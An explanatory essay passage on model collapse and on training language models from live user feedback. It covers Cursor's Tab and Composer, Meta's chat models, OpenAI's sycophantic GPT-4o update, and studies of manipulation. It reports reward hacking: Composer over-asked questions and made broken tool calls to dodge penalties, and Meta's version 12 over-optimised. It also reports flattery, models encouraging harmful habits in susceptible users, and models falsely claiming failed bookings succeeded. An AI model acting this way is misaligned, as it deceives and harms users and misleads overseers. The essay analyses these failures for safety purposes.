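Language models influence their future training data more directly, because text they write ends up on the web, where developers collect it. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a 2024 paper by Shumailov and others, which reported that models trained repeatedly on generated text lost rare events and became narrower, a decline called model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that collapse typically appears within a few generations of models if each generation gets too little fresh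 real data.

Sampling error alone can reduce variety when models are retrained on their own output. If a phrase has a probability of 1 in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 phrases will not contain it. If the phrase is missing, a simple model fitted only to that sample will never produce it again. Variety also shrinks when each generation fits a bell curve to 100 samples from the previous generation's curve. The fitted variance falls by 1% per generation on average, so less than 1% remains after 500 generations.

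That calculation assumes that each generation's data replace all earlier data. If developers instead keep the original 100 real samples and everything generated since, the expected variance never falls below 98% of the true value. This follows from a bound by Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, who also add fresh real data to the growing pool without labelling it. They prove that the fitted bell curve converges to the true one exactly when

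$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \big(\text{fresh real data in round } t \text{ as a share of the whole pool}\big) = \infty$$

Any fixed share of real data in each new batch satisfies this, even 1%, but the share strongly affects how fast the estimate improves. If less than half of each batch is generated, the squared error in the mean falls in inverse proportion to the amount of data, as it would with only real data. If 90% is generated, halving that error takes 32 times as much data, and if 99% is generated, it takes about 10¹⁵ times as much. Filtering out generated data is therefore most useful when there is a lot of it. In a pool of a million examples with 90–95% generated in each batch, perfect filtering would help about as much as having a thousand times as much real data.

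Hardt treats real text as the stable signal and removes sampling error by assuming unlimited samples. If each new training set is 90% text from the latest model and 10% real text, the model's error shrinks by a tenth per round and reaches a tenth of its original size in 22 rounds. If developers also keep all the older generated text, the error shrinks far more slowly, because the training data still contains every earlier model's mistakes. A tenfold reduction then takes about ten billion times as many rounds. Keeping the older text protects against new sampling errors, but where developers can tell real text from generated text, it would be better to keep the real text and discard the old generated text.

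Experiments with neural networks broadly agree. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) trained language models over several generations and measured how well they predicted real text. Models trained only on generated text collapsed. When the team kept all earlier data but added no new real documents, performance neither improved nor got much worse. It improved when three-quarters of each new training set consisted of fresh real documents. Turgeman and Tirer found a similar pattern with an image generator, but the generator eventually stopped improving when a large share of its training images were generated, which their theory doesn't predict.

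Researchers disagree about whether keeping real data prevents model collapse. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result in which collapse persists even when real and generated data are mixed, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as collapse, since a model can stop improving, or perform worse than one trained only on real data, without getting steadily worse.

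In reinforcement learning, a correct answer key adds information much as fresh real text does. Users' reactions can also add information, but they depend partly on the model's output.

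## Training on feedback from live users

Users' reactions contain information that no stored dataset has, such as whether a programmer kept a suggested line of code. But reactions can come late, be mistaken or reflect politeness, and the model can influence the people who give them. Cursor, Meta and OpenAI have each described training a product on users' reactions, including something that went wrong.

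### Cursor's code-completion model

Cursor makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next change after every keystroke or cursor movement, and the programmer presses Tab to accept the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model handles over 400 million requests a day.

They explain the reward with a simplified example. Suppose the model should show a suggestion only if the chance p that the programmer will accept it is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is then

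$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to make no suggestion when it is unlikely to be right. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The training method needs suggestions from the current policy, so Cursor deploys each new checkpoint to users before calculating the next update. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

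The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so almost all of the benefit was in fewer interruptions. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejected suggestions would fall from 70 to 49.

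### Composer and its two reward hacks

In 2026 Cursor applied the same approach to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's instructions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the loop:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint.
2. Cursor converts billions of tokens (word pieces) of these interactions into rewards.
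3. Training adjusts the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint runs through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench.
5. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor deploys it.

The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the training data almost fully on-policy. In an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%.

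The post gives no margins of error, and its first figure should be read alongside the number of edits users keep. Suppose Composer makes 60 easy edits, of which users keep 95%, and 40 risky ones, of which they keep 70%. Users keep 85% overall. If the model asks questions instead of making half of the risky edits, that figure rises to 89%, but users keep 71 edits instead of 85.

Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so asking a question was safer than attempting an edit that the user might undo. Cursor wanted some questions because some requests are ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged the model from asking too many. The share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed the drop through monitoring and changed the reward function.

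The other hack involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. On a task that the model solves 30% of the time, a genuine attempt has an expected reward of −0.4. An example with a broken tool call is discarded, so it has no effect on training. Broken calls can still become more common indirectly, because each failed attempt makes genuine attempts less likely, and some of the lost probability can go to broken calls. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

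Both hacks exploited an outcome with no penalty. For the Tab model, a reward of zero for silence was deliberate, because a missing suggestion does a programmer little harm. Composer's users had asked it to do something, so doing nothing was much worse for them than the reward reflected.

### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on feedback from real users, but is also more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to get something done, so they object when the model cheats, and each attempted hack in effect produces a bug report.

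Cursor's own examples support only part of this. Users presumably disliked the broken tool calls, but the company was discarding the data that would have shown it. Employees noticed the excessive questions because they were monitoring the editing rate. In both cases, people at Cursor had to change the training system before the model's behaviour improved.

The argument also depends on what users can see. Kongsilp (2026) tested this in *Learning through Discernment* with small language models that worked on 30 tasks a day and trained every night on the attempts that a judge accepted. The study covered 127 runs, each lasting up to a simulated year. One judge was a separate, frozen model that read the user's reaction but not the result.

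In a shopping simulation, the users knew whether they had received the right product, but some politely thanked the model after a failure. An early version of the judge counted these thanks as approval, and three of five runs trained on such failures on the first night and collapsed. A later version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of five runs with this version stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes, but they later declined.

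In a customer-service simulation, the customers saw the conversation but not the database that the model was supposed to change. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it. Reading reactions more accurately can't fix this, because the customers didn't know that the model had failed.

These experiments used small models and simulated users, but the distinction applies to Composer too. A programmer soon notices a broken tool call but may not notice a security flaw for months, and Composer's feedback usually arrives within an hour. Cursor's claim is therefore most plausible for failures that users notice before the reward is calculated.

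### CharacterFlywheel: 15 versions of a chat model

Nie and colleagues at Meta worked more slowly and relied less on direct reactions. They developed seven versions of their chat model before its public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight more by April 2025. In each round they sampled recent conversations, paid annotators to compare replies, retrained the reward models and then trained a new policy. Seven of the eight models deployed after launch increased engagement in week-long tests. Version 11, for example, increased engagement depth by 18.2%.

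Meta also trained models to predict what users would do, such as continue a conversation or give a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues found these models unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

- Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so the models favoured long answers over questions.
- A thumbs-up often came at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.
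- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between kinds of conversation, so a model could score the kind of conversation instead of the reply.
- The models gave too much weight to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

The first bias is the opposite of the one in Composer, which asked too many questions. Meta now uses two of these models only to help select good replies for supervised fine-tuning, and bases reinforcement learning on the annotators' choices.

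Version 12 was overoptimised for the reward model. Its reward-model win rate on user traffic was 70.7%, well above the 50–65% of successful versions. On conversations from internal testing, the rate was only 43.7%, meaning the reward model usually scored the old version higher. In the test on users, depth of engagement fell by 2.9% and breadth rose by only 0.05%.

The team concluded that the policy had moved into a region where the reward model was unreliable. The team now treats a large gap between the two rates as a warning and aims for 60%, with a limit of 65%. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. One failure and three successes are weak evidence for an exact number, especially since other things changed between versions. The purpose of the limit is to restrict how far each version moves before new comparisons arrive, without restricting the total distance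 over many versions.

Meta's reward models also went out of date quickly. On stored conversations, one trained on data up to 23 September 2024 chose the reply that annotators preferred in 72.5% of pairs from its own batch, but only 57.2% of pairs from the batch of 18 October. Since guessing would give 50%, it lost about two-thirds of its advantage over chance in under a month. In conversations that annotators held themselves, accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%. Retraining with the October data raised accuracy on the October batch of stored conversations to 72.1%, with little loss on the September batch.

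Prompts also become outdated, which is why using fresh ones increased depth by 10.6%. But recent conversations can also pass on a model's bad habits. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model, yet the average number of emojis per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The policy was imitating the emojis in earlier turns, so the team began to clean up the prompts as well.

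### Is engagement a fit target?

Meta measures breadth as the average share of periods in the test week in which a user engages with the product, and depth as the average amount of engagement among users who engage at all. Depth can therefore rise when light users leave. Suppose 50 people chat for 20 minutes and another 50 for 5 minutes, an average of 12.5. If 20 of the light users leave, the average rises by 15% to 14.4 minutes, although total use falls by 8%. Reporting breadth alongside depth helps reveal this. For most of Meta's versions, both rose.

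A more basic problem is that neither measure shows whether the conversations did people any good. The bedtime reminders on the Chinese video platform increased late-night use, even though they were part of a campaign about sleep. Nie and colleagues describe their product as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but they measure its success primarily by breadth and depth.

Between versions 1 and 15, the share of the model's replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%. The team counts both changes as improvements. Many users would agree, but positive replies aren't always helpful.

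Engagement was a useful check on the reward model because it revealed the problem with version 12. It is much less suitable as the final goal, particularly for companionship, where both dependence and satisfaction can increase use. Retraining can also hide dissatisfaction. If people who dislike the product leave, the model may fit the remaining users' data well, and the system can become performatively stable without serving the people who left.

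### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

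The other changes included better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but the combination could still be harmful. Suppose a balanced answer originally scores 0.30 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces this lead by 0.12. Any one change leaves a lead of 0.18, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.06, so training starts to favour it. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and has not published an experiment that separates the effects.

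The update went through several checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but no release test measured flattery |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users |

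The A/B test was a poor safeguard against flattery because it measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too, and a larger test would only have measured their approval more precisely. The expert testers were a more independent source, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users.

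By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added tests for flattery to its release process and said that problems with behaviour, including personality and honesty, could now block a release even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to experts' impressions and long-term satisfaction, and to consider an early testing phase for volunteers. Letting behaviour problems block a release is probably the most important change, because a test for flattery would not have been added before someone thought of flattery as a problem to test for.

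### Models that target susceptible users

Everyone who used the April update could see its flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training on users' ratings could also produce harmful behaviour that most users would never see. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users, using KTO, a method that learns from individual good and bad examples instead of pairs of examples.

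In one setting, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about problems such as drug use. Some users were susceptible, meaning that they gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to encourage these users' harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to everyone else, even when only 2% of users were susceptible.

Targeting susceptible users earns the model the highest possible reward. Suppose these users give 1 for encouragement and 0 for caution, and all others do the opposite. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that is always cautious earns an average of 0.98, while one that adjusts to each user earns 1. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about 20 in which the second model behaved badly. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

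In another setting, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the error and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The team then used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The model stopped lying about bookings, but learned to talk users out of making them, for example by mentioning the weather at their destination. Adding safety examples to the training data didn't help much either, even when they made up 75% of it. The examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests.

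The same kinds of behaviour appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All the users were simulated, and some of their preferences were deliberately extreme. In most versions of the therapy setting, the prompt described the susceptible users as gullible, but the result held without that description.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of these settings and trained 11 models with GRPO. Larger models exploited susceptible users less in the therapy setting, but more when giving general advice or discussing politics. In follow-up experiments with the advice setting, much of this difference arose because larger models responded more cautiously when told to act as therapists, but were better at recognising from a user's writing style that the user wanted approval.

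The original safety training offered some protection. Two models without it learned much more harmful behaviour in the therapy setting than their safety-trained versions. Eshuijs and colleagues think this is because GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model already gives. However, neither the models' initial answers nor most standard safety tests reliably predicted which models would become harmful. Developers would therefore need to test a model again after training, with users like those it will serve.

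### OpenClaw-RL: learning from every reply

OpenClaw-RL (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a research system that trains a personal agent while people use it. It extracts two kinds of feedback from whatever follows the agent's action, such as a user's reply or an error message.

A judge model rates the action as good, bad or neutral. If the user's reply contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns it into a short hint. The agent's own model then rereads its answer with the hint added to the prompt, and the resulting changes in its probabilities show which word pieces to make more or less likely in future. Ratings are available more often than hints but contain less detail.

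The experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model and three simulated users: a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher. Each user had a simple preference, such as long and detailed marking. The team counted how many sessions the agent needed before it could satisfy the preference without a reminder. Mem0 and Cognee are systems that store notes about users and leave the weights unchanged.

| Method | One model shared by all three users | Separate training for each user |
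|---|---|---|
| Ratings and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Ratings only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Changing the weights was faster than storing notes when the users shared a model, but not when each user's model was trained separately. The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"* reports that in an earlier version of the study, the agent's score with the student rose from 0.17 to 0.76 after only eight training steps.

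What one user wants may be bad for others. The student wanted homework that didn't look as if an AI had written it. The teaching assistant and the teacher used the same model to mark and comment on that homework, but neither could give feedback on how it had been produced.

### Should deployment change the weights at all?

The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that AI companies are wasting their most valuable data. It estimates that 30–50% of a company's computing power goes to running models for users, and almost none of that work improves the models. Skills such as running a business are also hard to practise in a simulation. The essay also considers the opposite view, that a model might learn a job without any change to its weights if its working context could hold six months of experience.

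*RADE* (2026) recommends dividing the task by timescale. An assistant may have to remember a preference tomorrow and follow a new company policy next week without losing abilities that its developers tested last month. Memory can handle the fast changes, while weight updates should be less frequent and accompanied by regression tests, which check that old abilities still work.

Facts are especially well suited to external storage. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) studied models that learn from a stream of claims, some of them false. It recommends looking facts up in documents if they change often or someone may later need to trace or remove them. Writing new facts into the weights lowered retention of unrelated facts by 3–4 percentage points.

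A user's reply can also be hard to interpret. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that one reply may imply several changes for different situations, or may offer no reliable reason for a lasting change. "Keep it short", for example, may apply to one email or to everything the user asks for. If the model guesses wrong, a note in memory is easy to correct, but a weight update may affect other users.

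Few studies directly compare memory with weight updates. *Continual-ARC* (2026) screened about 200 benchmarks and methods and found none that did so on recurring tasks. The two can also work together. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) found signs that reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks can improve how agents use their stored experience. On current evidence, memory seems the better default for facts and personal preferences, while weight updates seem better suited to skills that many users need, especially when success can be checked without relying on user approval.

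### Gates, staged release and rollback

The systems differ widely in how much testing a new version gets before everyone uses it.

| System | Time between versions | Checks before full release | Response to a known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer | As little as five hours | Automatic tests | Changed the reward |
| Meta's chat models | About a month | Automatic tests, safety review and a week-long A/B test | Limited the reward-model win rate |
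| GPT-4o in early 2025 | Two to three months | Automatic tests, safety tests, expert testers and a small A/B test | Changed the prompt, then restored the old version |
| OpenClaw-RL | 16 training samples | No release test among its four main components | Not applicable; all users were simulated |

Frequent releases leave less time to test each checkpoint, which limits what a release gate can detect. Meta typically gives a new model to 10% of users and compares them with another 10% for a week. At Composer's fastest pace, about 33 new checkpoints would appear in that time. Cursor can still run longer A/B tests, but it can't wait for their results before releasing each checkpoint.

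Frequent releases also let small losses accumulate. Suppose a gate compares each checkpoint only with the one before and can't detect a drop of less than one percentage point. Twenty updates that each lose half a point would all pass, and the model would be ten points worse after about four days. Also comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version would reveal the decline. Developers would still need to replace the test questions occasionally, because a gate that runs several times a day uses the same questions more than a thousand times a year.

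Staged release limits how many people a bad version can reach, but it doesn't make their feedback more reliable. A small test could have caught GPT-4o's flattery only if someone had measured flattery or acted on the experts' doubts. Detecting harm to susceptible users would require breaking down the results by type of user, because a 2% minority hardly affects the average.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) says that developers should use only a sandbox or simulated services to train agents that can delete files or spend money, because reinforcement learning works by trying unexpected actions. It also says that risky actions should require a person's approval after release. Composer's loop departs from the first rule by learning from work on customers' real projects, so it depends more on the programmer to review what the model does.

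Personal models make central testing even harder, because every user may have a different version. Kongsilp gave the shopping models a fixed exam every morning, but only to measure their progress. The exam could also have triggered a rollback to the previous day's weights whenever the score fell sharply. That would probably have caught the three runs that collapsed after their first night.

Restoring old weights doesn't fix the cause of the failure. If OpenAI had retrained the earlier GPT-4o with the same rewards, it would probably have produced another flattering model. Conversations with the bad version may also remain in the data for the next update, so developers need to record which version produced each one.

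An agent's memory can preserve a problem in the same way. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that stored notes can change a model's behaviour after it has passed its safety tests, even if its weights stay the same. It recommends versioning both the notes and the weights, and making rollbacks of each separately auditable. If a company restores last week's model but keeps this week's memories, it has restored only part of the system it tested.
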